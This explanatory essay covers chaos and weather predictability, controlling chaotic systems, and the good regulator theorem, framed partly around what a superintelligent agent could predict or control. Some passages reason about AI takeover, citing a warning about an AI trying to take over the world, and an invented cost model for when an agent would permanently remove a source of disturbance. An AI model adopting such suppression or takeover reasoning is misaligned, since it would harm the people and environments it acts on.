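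| Steps of improvement | Horizon in days, if every step adds 5 days | Horizon in days, if each step adds 0.63 times the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 50 | 13.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 13.5 |

If the doubling time of errors is constant, each further day of prediction takes more capacity but is always possible. In Lorenz's scheme, nearly all the days come from the first few refinements, so the 40 extra days in the earlier example would shrink to a few. *The real butterfly effect* argues that Lorenz used the phrase "butterfly effect" for this absolute limit on prediction, and that ordinary sensitivity to the starting state is something weaker.

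The argument depends on how much energy the small scales hold. If they hold too little, the steps do not get shorter and the barrier disappears. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for an energy distribution with strong small scales. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) found, also in two dimensions, that a large number of interacting motions can improve the predictability of the largest ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) questioned how much the smallest scales matter in practice. In the simulations of two winter storms they examined, the initial errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths, so regional forecasts may often fail because of large-scale errors present from the start.

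*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar figure of two weeks to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, not to Lorenz's 1969 argument. The report extrapolated from an early model of the global atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days. Two weeks is 2.8 doublings, which would make the initial error about a seventh of the tolerable one. By the horizon formula alone, halving the initial error would have added five days, so something like Lorenz's argument is needed to show that better instruments cannot extend the limit beyond two weeks.

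Later estimates are only a little higher. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In experiments with models fine enough to represent storms, errors levelled off at 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts extends some skill to about 23 days. According to *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017), models with a resolution of a kilometre or less would probably improve forecasts very little, except for those an hour or two ahead.

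### Testing the limit with hindsight

Theory guarantees that predictability decays but, as Lorenz (1975) pointed out, it does not give the rate. The usual way to estimate the rate, described by Lorenz (1982), is to run a model from two or more similar starting states, treat one run as the truth, and measure how quickly the others depart from it. This shows how chaotic the model is, but the real atmosphere may differ.

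Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would make a model follow the weather that actually occurred. They used a coarse version of GraphCast to make two forecasts for every day of 2020, 732 in all. For each forecast, they ran the model and compared the result with ERA5, the European weather centre's reconstruction of past weather. They then traced the error back through the network to the starting state and adjusted that state to reduce the error. They repeated this many times while extending the forecast from two days to 14, and extended a subset of 61 forecasts to 32 days.

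The adjusted starting states reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average, and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In the longer runs, forecasts of the pressure pattern at mid-altitude stayed above the usual threshold of practical skill for 27.5 days and were statistically better than the unadjusted forecasts for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim took this as a sign that the atmosphere may be predictable on large scales for at least a month, and that errors in small features may affect the large ones only weakly.

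The method needs the weather of the following weeks as an input, so nobody can yet use it to make a real forecast. The result also provides no direct evidence about small scales, which this version of GraphCast does not represent. The new starting states may also have compensated for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to a different machine-learned model, Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was only 21 per cent, on day four, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day.

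The horizon formula suggests another reason for caution, because small differences within GraphCast itself double about once a day and so grow about a billionfold over 30 days. A starting state that reproduces a month of weather may therefore depend on digits that no instrument could measure. Vonich and Hakim had to switch to arithmetic with more digits to get past two weeks.

In their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for adjusting the starting state and 80 per cent for adjusting both. Changing 1,536 numbers in the model, about 0.004 per cent of the total, removed 71 per cent of the error at day ten. If such a small change to the model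 works almost as well as correcting the starting state, a good match with a known outcome is weak evidence that either correction is true.

Vonich and Hakim then added Pangu-Weather as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21. A change that helps both models is more likely to be a real correction, but the models may also share mistakes, since GraphCast was trained on ERA5 and the test compares both models with it. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain about their earlier reading of the 30-day result, because they cannot tell where the model stops following the weather and starts overfitting to it. Machine learning has greatly reduced the computing needed to run a forecast, but these experiments do not show that the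 two-week limit is wrong.

### Ceilings at any level of intelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), researchers at AI Impacts, argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a superintelligence could achieve only limited performance on some tasks. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computation and memory, that still obeys the laws of physics. Instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where people have tested them, and algorithms make numerical errors. An agent can reduce some of this uncertainty, but with only logarithmic returns. It can't remove thermal and quantum noise, and chaos amplifies whatever uncertainty remains.

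The natural objection is that a state nobody can measure now may become measurable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* wrote that chaos may describe an observer's relationship to a phenomenon rather than the phenomenon itself. Another commenter, in the discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, gave the example of a coin toss, which is random to the person calling it but predictable to a robot watching it through a high-speed camera.

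Heninger and Johnson, however, base their case on physical limits rather than on present ignorance. One is quantum mechanics, which gives probabilities for what an observer will find. Heninger thinks even a superintelligence probably could not work out which result will occur. The other is the second law of thermodynamics. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) cites Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast atoms from slow ones and so creates temperature differences without doing work, which the second law forbids. An agent that could measure and predict the motion of individual atoms could do the same, so an agent bound by the second law cannot make such measurements and predictions.

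This second ground is weaker than it looks. By Landauer's principle, the demon can know about atoms without violating the second law of thermodynamics, as long as it expends energy to erase what it has recorded. But recording the exact thermal state of one gram of water at room temperature would take about 4 × 10²³ bits, and the agent would also have to collect them without disturbing the water. The atomic-level noise is therefore unknowable in practice.

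That noise reaches the scale that matters only if chaos amplifies it at every scale in between. This happens in pinball but not in a digital computer, because engineers make sure that each bit settles firmly at 0 or 1, and the jitter of the atoms averages out.

Brains are somewhere in between. According to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos*, the strongest evidence of chaos comes from single cells such as the giant nerve fibre of the squid. AI Impacts also reports evidence from small networks, such as coupled groups of one kind of guinea-pig brain cell, which lose one bit of predictability every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The retina's response to a flashing light repeats with every flash at up to 9 flashes a second, then with every second flash, and from 12 a second with every fourth, before it becomes chaotic above 15. For the brain as a whole, AI Impacts finds the evidence ambiguous.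 Scalp recordings are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, with one bit lost every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity show chaos or noise.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would not match its behaviour for more than a second. The figures support this only in part. How long a copy stays accurate depends on how many bits of accuracy it starts with, as well as how long it takes to lose each one. At the guinea-pig rate, a copy accurate to one part in a million, or 20 bits, would last 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. At the seizure rate, it would last 6 to 10 seconds. Both are too short for most purposes, so the broad conclusion holds.

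More importantly, many aspects of behaviour are not chaotic. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is easy to predict long in advance. One commenter on LessWrong agreed that nobody could forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead, but called this "a crazy thing to expect anyway". Others objected to the inference that people would therefore be hard to manipulate, since people manipulate one another all the time without simulating neurons. Chaos probably does limit how precisely brains can be predicted, but this constrains an agent only if its plan depends on such details.

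### What stays predictable

Some things remain predictable beyond the horizon. In Paris, next July will almost certainly be warmer than January, and the temperature will not reach 70 degrees Celsius, though no one can say whether it will rain on a given day. The sun and the seasons set these limits and averages, and small errors in measuring today's weather barely affect them. In terms of the law of requisite variety, the forecaster's uncertainty grows only until it equals that of someone who knows just the climate records. Heninger and Johnson put that point at about ten days for simulations of the atmosphere, after which historical averages do better.

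Statistical predictions are often enough to act on. An engineer can size a storm drain without knowing when storms will come, and an insurer can set a premium without knowing whose house will burn. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than people at this kind of prediction, since it may find patterns in chaotic motion that people have missed.

In some chaotic systems, even the statistics are unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the distribution of outcomes changes in ways nobody can foresee. For example, when a river breaks through its bank and cuts a new channel, the flood records of the old one become useless. In multistable chaos, the system can settle into any of several patterns of behaviour with different statistics, depending on how it starts. An observer who knows each pattern perfectly may still not know which one to expect. AI Impacts reports that chaos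 in the brain is often both non-stationary and multistable, with rapid switches between states.

Human affairs seem to be predictable far ahead, but only up to a limit. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a 2016 preprint, reviews the Good Judgment Project, a tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which participants gave probabilities for events such as a missile test by a certain date. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, while the others scored 0.37. At the end of the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

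The superforecasters tripled the range without special access to information, and they beat intelligence analysts who could read classified data. If chaos had been what limited the ordinary participants, tripling the range would have required far more precise information about the world. The others were evidently limited by how they used the information they had, which is where more computation helps most. These are human scores from more than a decade ago, so they don't set an upper limit on what AI systems can do. But they support Sotala's view that the existence of limits is no reason to think people are close to them.

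However, Tetlock's earlier study, which the same preprint describes, found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who study expert judgement, blamed the unpredictability of political events and asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The sex of each was roughly an even chance, so about three bits of information, settled inside three cells, shaped decades of history. Population growth is much steadier than politics, so the example does not prove that all long-term forecasting is hopeless.

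### What the unpredictable part does to the argument

The reply from abundant computation assumed that an agent could use computation to predict the disturbances it faces. It can't do this beyond the prediction horizon, so the reply fails for that part of the world's variety. The size of that part depends on the agent as well as the world, because an agent only needs a forecast early enough to respond. Someone who needs a minute to fetch an umbrella can use a forecast for the next hour, but a farmer deciding what to sow for a harvest six months away has only climate statistics. Computation can shorten the time it takes to plan a response, but not the time it takes a crop to grow.

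An agent that needs reliable results despite this unpredictable remainder has to buffer against it or suppress it. The earlier example left out buffering, so if one of the four bits cannot be forecast, the agent has to suppress at least one bit, however easy modelling becomes. With buffering, a farmer who cannot foresee a drought can store grain in a granary, using drought statistics to decide how large it should be. The case for suppression is stronger when the statistics are also unreliable, because then nobody can tell how large a granary would be enough.

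Even so, an agent can sometimes avoid a chaotic part of the world without changing it. Heninger describes how professional pinball players keep the ball away from the disks by catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to the flippers. One commenter passed on a claim that they can play for days without losing a ball. The players leave the disks in place, and unlimited computation would not give them a reason to send the ball toward them.

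## What suppression costs, and why it also needs a model

The mathematician John von Neumann thought the unpredictable part of the weather would be the easiest to control. In *Birds and Frogs*, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a lecture von Neumann gave around 1950, while running a project in Princeton to build an early electronic computer. He planned to use the computer to divide the atmosphere at any moment into stable and unstable regions. "Stable regions we can predict," von Neumann said. "Unstable regions we can control." A small push has a large effect in an unstable region, so aircraft with smoke generators could steer the weather in any direction by warming or cooling a well-chosen patch of air. They could stop a hurricane, for example, by cooling the air before it started to rise. Von Neumann expected computers to be powerful enough within ten years, and weather control to be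 routine in the 1960s.

Dyson blamed the failure of this plan on chaos, which von Neumann did not know about. Unstable air is very often chaotic, and a small push usually moves a chaotic system into another chaotic motion that is just as unpredictable. Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote an earlier version of this argument from Dyson's 1985 lectures, where he called chaotic motion generally "neither predictable nor controllable". He is right that someone who pushes once and then only watches has changed the weather without knowing what he has changed it to. But von Neumann's aircraft could have gone up again the next day to give another push.

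### Steering a chaotic system

Five years after Dyson's lectures, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) explained in *Controlling Chaos* how to make a chaotic system settle into a regular cycle. One way is to make a "large and possibly costly alteration" that completely changes the system's behaviour. They assumed the controller could not do this and could only make small adjustments to one setting.

Their method relies on a property of chaotic motion, which is that it passes close to an unlimited number of regular cycles. A system that started exactly on one of these cycles would follow it forever. In practice there is always some deviation, which grows until the system wanders off. The controller's job is to keep correcting the deviation while it is still small:

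1. Let the system run freely and record some quantity that is easy to measure. Find some of the cycles in the record and choose the most useful one.
2. Use the record to estimate how fast deviations from that cycle grow in one direction and shrink in another, and how far the cycle moves when the setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system happens to come close to the chosen cycle, as a chaotic system eventually will.
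4. Adjust the setting just enough for the next pass to land on the line along which deviations shrink. The system then approaches the cycle by itself.
5. Measure again on every pass and correct again if necessary.

Dubé and Després illustrate this with the logistic map, a common simple model of an insect population. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is r·x·(1 − x), and for r = 3.8 the sequence is chaotic. A population of 0.7368 would stay the same every year, but a small deviation from it grows by a factor of 1.8 each year, so 0.0001 becomes more than 0.1 in about 12 years. Suppose the controller finds the population 0.0001 too high. It can return the population to 0.7368 by raising r from 3.8 to 3.80093 for one year. Dubé and Després made the map follow five different cycles in turn, for 2,000 steps each, without ever changing r by more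 than 0.1 per cent.

A controller that makes only small pushes has to wait longer for the system to come close enough to the target cycle. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait. In their numerical example, it implies that a controller limited to pushes a tenth as large waits about fifteen times as long. Noise does no harm if it is always small compared with the largest permitted push. A rare large shock throws the system off the cycle, and the system then wanders chaotically until it comes close to the cycle again.

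Experiments soon confirmed the method in systems with a few variables, and Dubé and Després wrote that "von Neumann's dream had become reality". This was far too optimistic for the weather, because the atmosphere would take hopelessly long to come close to a chosen global pattern. But the method does refute Dyson's general claim, since the sensitivity to small differences that ruins long forecasts also allows a tiny change in r to hold a population steady.

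Steering of this kind is a form of suppression, since the system now visits a few states instead of many. It takes very little force, but it requires a model of the system's behaviour, if only near one cycle. The controller has to learn that model by watching the system before it can suppress anything.

### The data-rate theorem

Because this controller looks only one step ahead, the prediction horizon does not stop it. What it needs is a supply of fresh measurements, and control theory has an exact minimum for that. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) summarizes the result, known as the data-rate theorem. Write λᵢ for the factor by which a deviation in direction i grows in each time step. To stabilize a linear system, a controller must receive more than

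R = Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

bits per time step, where the sum covers only the unstable directions, those in which deviations grow.

Suppose a system has one unstable direction, in which errors double every two days, and a controller knows a quantity to within a range one centimetre wide. After two days the range is two centimetres wide. One bit, identifying the left or right half, narrows it to one centimetre again, and the controller can then move the quantity back to where it should be. If the controller gets less than one bit every two days, the range keeps widening, however good its computation is. The borderline is therefore half a bit a day, and a controller needs just over that for each unstable direction. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that every unstable direction requires its own stream of messages, so the requirements add up.

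By the horizon formula, a forecaster facing the same system needs 20 more bits (binary digits) of precision to see 40 days further ahead. The controller also needs 20 bits to keep the system steady for 40 days, but it can collect them one at a time from crude measurements, while the forecaster needs all 20 at the start, from one very fine measurement. Over a year, each needs about 183 bits. The forecaster would have to get them from an initial measurement accurate to about one part in 10⁵⁵, which no instrument will ever make. The controller only has to find out every two days which half of a range the quantity is in, which takes one bit. An agent can therefore hold a chaotic system steady for far longer than anyone could forecast it.

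However, the controller must keep intervening indefinitely. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's post, one commenter suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because anyone who knows their state and dynamics can direct them with very weak influence. Another agreed, "but only with ongoing intervention", since a controller that loses contact with a chaotic system can no longer direct it. If the controller in the example loses contact for 20 days, its uncertainty grows from one centimetre to ten metres.

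The sensor does not have to send messages at regular intervals. In the scheme from *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014), the sensor transmits only when the system has drifted so far that it is about to break its performance limit. With one unstable direction and no disturbances, a long-run data rate equal to the theoretical minimum is enough for this scheme.

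The theorem guarantees only that deviations will not grow without limit, which is less than an agent usually wants. According to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), noise does not affect the minimum rate for this guarantee, but it does affect the rate needed to keep performance at a chosen level. For nonlinear systems such as the atmosphere, the formula applies to holding the system near an equilibrium, not to stabilizing it from any starting state. Like Touchette and Lloyd's bound, the theorem gives a number of bits but leaves out the resources needed to measure the system and push it. If errors in a thunderstorm double every ten minutes, controlling one unstable direction takes at least 144 bits a day. Any telephone line could carry that much data, but someone would still have to measure and push the storm all day.

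### Acting only when a burst is coming

Few agents need a system to repeat the same cycle. A coastal town wants to avoid hurricanes, but it doesn't want every afternoon to be identical. In *Closed-loop adaptive control of extreme events in a turbulent flow*, Farazmand and Sapsis (2019) designed a controller that aimed to prevent only the extreme events, and tested it on a simulated fluid.

The fluid fills a flat square, and a steady force pushes neighbouring bands of it in opposite directions. Its motion is chaotic, with occasional bursts in which the rate at which it loses energy to friction rises several standard deviations above the average. Farazmand and Sapsis treated the flow as a sum of more than 16,000 waves of different sizes. They had found earlier that one of the largest waves passes most of its energy to a wave a quarter as long shortly before a burst, so weakness in that large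 wave is a sign that a burst is coming.

They used long simulations to estimate the probability of a burst for each strength of the large wave, two to four times as far ahead as a typical eddy takes to turn over. They counted anything more than two standard deviations above the average as a burst. The false positive rate was 0.85 per cent and the false negative rate was 0.26 per cent. These seem to be shares of all predictions. Since bursts are rare, the share of actual bursts that went unpredicted would then be higher than 0.26 per cent, though still small.

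The controller weakens the shorter wave before it can cause a burst. It applies a force of

−P·u/τ,

where u is the strength of the shorter wave, P is the estimated probability of a burst and τ is a fixed response time. While P is close to zero the controller does nothing. As P approaches one it works at full strength, and once the danger has passed it switches itself off. It never touches any other wave.

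The bursts disappeared with this controller. Farazmand and Sapsis repeated the test at four levels of turbulence, and each time the extreme values vanished while the distribution of ordinary values stayed nearly the same. The flow remained chaotic and lost little variety beyond a few rare states.

Farazmand and Sapsis also tried triggering the controller by the strength of the shorter wave, which it was damping, instead of by the warning from the large wave. It then prevented only some of the bursts. The force acted on the same wave in both versions, and only the prediction was worse. This is good evidence that precise suppression depends on a model. But the model can be quite incomplete, because they did not know what makes the large wave release its energy.

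Using a thicker fluid or stirring more gently could prevent the bursts without a sensor or a model of warning signs. The bursts occur in this flow when its Reynolds number, a measure of how strongly the motion outweighs the fluid's stickiness, is above 35. Either change would lower that number, but it would probably end the ordinary chaotic motion too.

The simulated controller had an easy task partly because it could measure the strength of the large wave exactly. Researchers drive similar flows in the laboratory by placing magnets under a thin layer of conducting liquid, but a controller there would need high-speed measurements, and the real flow might burst for other reasons. The simulated bursts also involved the whole flow, whereas hurricanes are local extremes. To prevent an extreme at one particular place, a controller would have to track where it was forming, which Farazmand and Sapsis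 considered out of reach at the time.

### Simulated weather control

Meteorologists have begun to test similar ideas on simple models of the atmosphere. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (Sawada, 2024) used a model by Lorenz in which 40 numbers, arranged in a ring, represent the weather at 40 places. The controller made up to 40 slightly different forecasts for about a day ahead. It acted only when the average forecast for some place rose above a level that about one in a thousand of the model's values exceed. It chose each push with the technique forecasters use to correct a model with new readings. It treated the desired future as an observation and calculated a small change to the present that would fit it.

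Pushes at fewer than three of the 40 places substantially reduced the worst extremes, while pushes at randomly chosen places were much less effective. The overall distribution of the weather stayed the same. At the gentlest settings, pushes averaging less than 0.16 in size lowered values above the 99.999th percentile by 0.2 to 0.6.

Sawada then gave the controller less computation, reducing the 40 forecasts to 20 and then to 10. The controller pushed harder and more often but achieved less, and its poorer forecasts caused it to mistime some pushes. In this experiment, more computation reduced the need for force, so an agent with plenty of computation could protect itself while disturbing the world less.

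Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, added seasons and noise to a smaller model with three variables. They fitted a statistical model that sorted its weather into nine regimes, one of which contained more than 90 per cent of the extremes. Their controller acted when the system seemed likely to enter that regime. It was active in only 2.5 per cent of the time steps and substantially reduced the peaks. They called the model highly simplified and thought that finding the best pushes in a full model of the atmosphere would take too much computation to be practical. They hoped that fast machine-learned weather models would help, which is one way faster computation could lead to more suppression.

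*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a realistic test. It simulated an idealized cyclone in a regional weather model covering a square 2,000 kilometres on each side. Every hour for three days, a controller made a one-hour forecast and could remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. It aimed to modestly weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The controller's solution was to dry the air about 250 kilometres from the centre, which weakened the tall clouds around the eye and so reduced the heat that drives the storm.

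The team tried six settings that confined the intervention to smaller and smaller areas. Five weakened the cyclone by similar amounts, though the more confined settings took longer. The sixth, the most confined, failed. Sawada and colleagues estimated that each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres. A previous study had concluded that weakening cyclones by cooling the sea would require covering about 100,000 square kilometres and would be infeasible.

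The smaller figure is still very large. The controller removed about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air near the surface. Over 1,000 square kilometres and to a height of 500 metres, that would be roughly 300,000 tonnes. Sawada and colleagues compared the effect to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent. Thin surface films have reduced evaporation by up to 50 per cent under ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on the open ocean or what side effects they would have there. A crew would also have to move the film as the storm developed.

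The simulated controller also had better information than it would have in practice. It received wind, temperature and humidity readings every ten kilometres across the storm, every hour, and its forecasts came from the same model that generated the "real" cyclone. The team said they were not trying to show that cyclones can be controlled. In real hurricanes, the American Project STORMFURY seeded clouds between 1962 and 1981 without establishing a reliable effect. So von Neumann's plan is no longer wrong in principle, as Dyson thought it was, but practical control of storms is still a long way off.

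### The costs of broad suppression

Broad suppression needs little of this sensing and timing, but it takes more energy. Cooling 100,000 square kilometres of sea by one degree to a depth of ten metres means removing about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules of heat. Cooling 1,000 square kilometres means removing a hundredth of that. A pump that brings up cold water doesn't have to supply all that energy, but the amount of water it must move still grows with the area.

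Von Neumann thought the main obstacle was predicting in detail what a drastic intervention would do, rather than finding the energy for it. In his 1955 essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, he suggested spreading a thin layer of dark material on ice fields so that they would absorb more sunlight and melt. He thought the investment would be comparable to building a railway system. But melting the ice would alter sea levels and rainfall, and measures in one region could affect another a quarter of the way round the globe. An agent can therefore suppress something bluntly without a model of it, but still needs a model to know what else will happen. Von Neumann believed that knowledge of the atmosphere was rapidly approaching the level required, but he was too hopeful, as he was in forecasting routine weather control.

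Most suppression also needs upkeep. Weeds grow back in a cleared field, and a heated house cools when the boiler stops. Whether upkeep takes information or only materials depends on how the agent achieves stability. Someone balancing a pencil on its tip has to watch and correct it constantly, as the data-rate theorem implies, but someone who lays it flat can walk away. Blunt suppression often works in the second way, by altering the system until the desired state is stable, which is its major advantage over steering.

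But a pencil lying flat can no longer do whatever it was standing upright for. Ott and colleagues made a similar point that a controller can use small pushes to switch a chaotic system between cycles to suit the task. If the system has only one stable cycle, small pushes can hardly change it, and a second task may need a second system. They suggested that designers might build chaos into a device on purpose. Similarly, a farmer who poisons every insect in an orchard kills the pollinators along with the pests, and then has to pay for beehives.

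Suppression can also destroy the information needed to improve it. If a thermostat keeps a house at exactly 20 degrees, the record of indoor temperature doesn't show how fast the house loses heat. An engineer would have to turn the heating off for a night to find out. The method for controlling chaos also begins with a record of free motion, and GraphCast learned to forecast from decades of varied weather. An agent that flattened the weather would stop collecting data on how weather behaves when control fails. It could keep the old records, but they would become less relevant as the world changed. A controller like Farazmand and Sapsis's loses much less of this information, because it lets the system run freely most of the time.

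Finally, a less varied environment may be harder to predict. Sotala warned that an AI system trying to take over the world might benefit from existing human research, which describes the world as it is now. Destructive action could replace the dynamics that people have studied with unstudied ones.

His warning can be stated in terms of entropy. A machine that goes through eight states in a fixed order has a variety of three bits, but an observer who knows the order has no uncertainty about the next state. A fair coin has a variety of one bit, and the observer is uncertain by one bit before each toss. An agent that replaced the machine with the coin would reduce variety but make its own predictions worse. Something similar could happen after an ecosystem loses a major predator, when fewer species remain but their numbers may swing in ways that the old records do not cover.

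An agent that suppresses variation it doesn't understand could get a lot wrong. Chaotic weather, for example, usually stays within limits, but Dyson regarded the reasons as an unsolved problem and pointed out that no law of physics forbids New Jersey from becoming as hot as India. Someone who suppressed the weather's ordinary ups and downs without solving that problem could not be sure that the limits would survive.

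The warning applies best to partial destruction. An agent that reduced a landscape to bare rock would face few surprises from it, because the physics of bare rock is simple and well known. But complete destruction takes more energy and eliminates every function the landscape had. If the agent needs steady conditions only in a small part of the landscape, enclosing that part, as a greenhouse does, is likely to take much less energy.

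### When blunt suppression is still cheaper

Despite these drawbacks, blunt methods sometimes work better than selective ones, most clearly when the targets are hard to sense. A hiker who boils stream water kills almost anything that could make her ill, without finding out what it was. To remove only the harmful microbes, she would need a laboratory and a separate treatment for each kind. Boiling takes the same amount of fuel no matter how many kinds there are, whereas under the data-rate theorem a controller needs a higher data rate for each additional unstable direction it has to manage.

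A single failure may also be unacceptable. A controller that misses a few bursts in a thousand is good enough for a laboratory fluid but not for a reactor. An agent that cannot tolerate any misses, or expects to lose contact with its sensors, has a reason to make the system stable on its own, even if steering it would take fewer resources in an ordinary year.

The other important case is permanent removal, after which suppression can stop. Smallpox has needed no vaccination campaigns since its eradication in the 1970s. Besides mass vaccination, eradication required health workers to track down cases and vaccinate the people around them, so they needed detailed knowledge of where the disease was.

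An invented example shows how permanence interacts with cheap computation. Suppose that removing a source of disturbance for good costs K, once. Leaving it in place and controlling it costs c a year, including the expected damage from misses, and the variety it contributes is worth v a year to the agent. If c is greater than v, removal is cheaper for an agent that plans to operate for more than

K/(c − v)

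years. With K at 100, c at 5 and v at zero, that is 20 years. If better prediction cuts c to 1, it becomes 100 years. So cheaper prediction protects the source from an agent with a short future, but an agent that expects to last for a thousand years would still remove it. (The example gives later costs the same weight as present ones. An agent that cares less about the distant future would wait longer or never act.) Better models may lower K as well, by locating the source more exactly, and then removal pays off sooner.

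An agent with no use for the variety only postpones removing its source. The result changes if the agent gets any use from the variety. With c at 1, a v of 0.5 doubles the period to 200 years, and once v reaches 1 the agent never gains by removing the source.

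## What the good regulator theorem implies for the choice

Eliminating the last cases of a disease requires a model of where they are, and steering a chaotic system requires a model of how it moves. A theorem from cybernetics seems to extend this to all regulation. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. They wrote that people had treated making a model as optional, and that the theorem made it compulsory.

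The good regulator theorem uses "model" in such a weak sense that a regulator can satisfy it while ignoring the world, so it does not show that a capable system would rather model the world's variety than suppress it. According to *good regulator theorem* (2021), a blog note, people usually read the theorem as a strong argument that AI needs methods built on explicit models. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, want to use it to design AI systems with a world model, meaning a compressed representation of the whole environment. Later theorems do show that some agents must have a real model, but they leave open what the agent uses it for.

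### The theorem and its proof

The setup is close to Ashby's table of outcomes. A system is in one of a set of states S, each with a fixed probability. The regulator makes a response from a set R, and the state and the response together determine an outcome in a set Z. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The bird's course, the wind and the light vary from shot to shot, and regulation succeeds if the hunter hits the bird every time. In the proof, a regulator is a table of probabilities p(r | s), the chance that it makes response r when the system is in state s.

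Conant and Ashby considered three measures of a regulator's success: whether all outcomes fall within a set of good ones, how little they deviate from a target on average, and how low their entropy is. They chose entropy because it also works for outcomes that can be classified but not measured, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as low as the system allows.

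The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, so that it always makes the same response to the same state. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator in state s sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z₂. Write p₁ and p₂ for the overall probabilities of these outcomes, and let p₁ be at least as large as p₂.
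2. Make the first response slightly more often in state s and the second slightly less, so that a probability δ moves from z₂ to z₁. As δ grows, the entropy changes at the rate log[(p₂ − δ)/(p₁ + δ)]. The fraction is below one, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls.
3. That is impossible, because the entropy was already as low as it could be. An optimal regulator therefore gives each state only one outcome.
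4. Several responses may produce that one outcome in a given state, and the regulator may choose among them at random. Always picking the same one leaves the outcomes unchanged. Doing this for every state produces a mapping.

"Simplest" therefore means only that the regulator contains no needless randomness. Conant and Ashby accepted that other regulators could be just as successful, but called them unnecessarily complex.

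A gardener's greenhouse illustrates the steps. A quarter of the days are cold, half are mild and a quarter are hot. The table shows the outcome for the greenhouse.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | **right** | cool | cool |
| Mild | warm | **right** | **right** |
| Hot | warm | warm | **right** |

Suppose she heats on cold days, opens the vents on hot days and tosses a coin on mild days to decide between heating and doing nothing. The greenhouse is at the right temperature on three quarters of days and too warm on the rest, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. The entropy falls to 0.54 bits if she heats on only a quarter of the mild days, and to zero if she never heats on them. If she instead tosses a coin on mild days between doing nothing and opening the vents, the greenhouse is always at the right temperature, but the coin is unnecessary. She can satisfy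 the theorem without it by either always doing nothing on mild days or always opening the vents on them. If she always opens the vents, she doesn't need to tell mild days from hot ones.

She also has a deep stone cellar with a heater and vents.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | warm | **right** | cool |
| Mild | warm | **right** | **right** |
| Hot | warm | **right** | warm |

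Here, doing nothing is optimal whatever the weather. That constant response is still a mapping from states to responses, so the theorem holds, and a gardener who never checks the weather counts as a model of it under Conant and Ashby's definition.

### What "model" means in the theorem

Conant and Ashby claim in their summary that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which ordinarily means that the states of the two match one to one. Their theorem establishes only a mapping, which can merge states. In the greenhouse it may merge two states, and in the cellar it merges all three. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their title, but they believed they had found one case that deserved its own statement.

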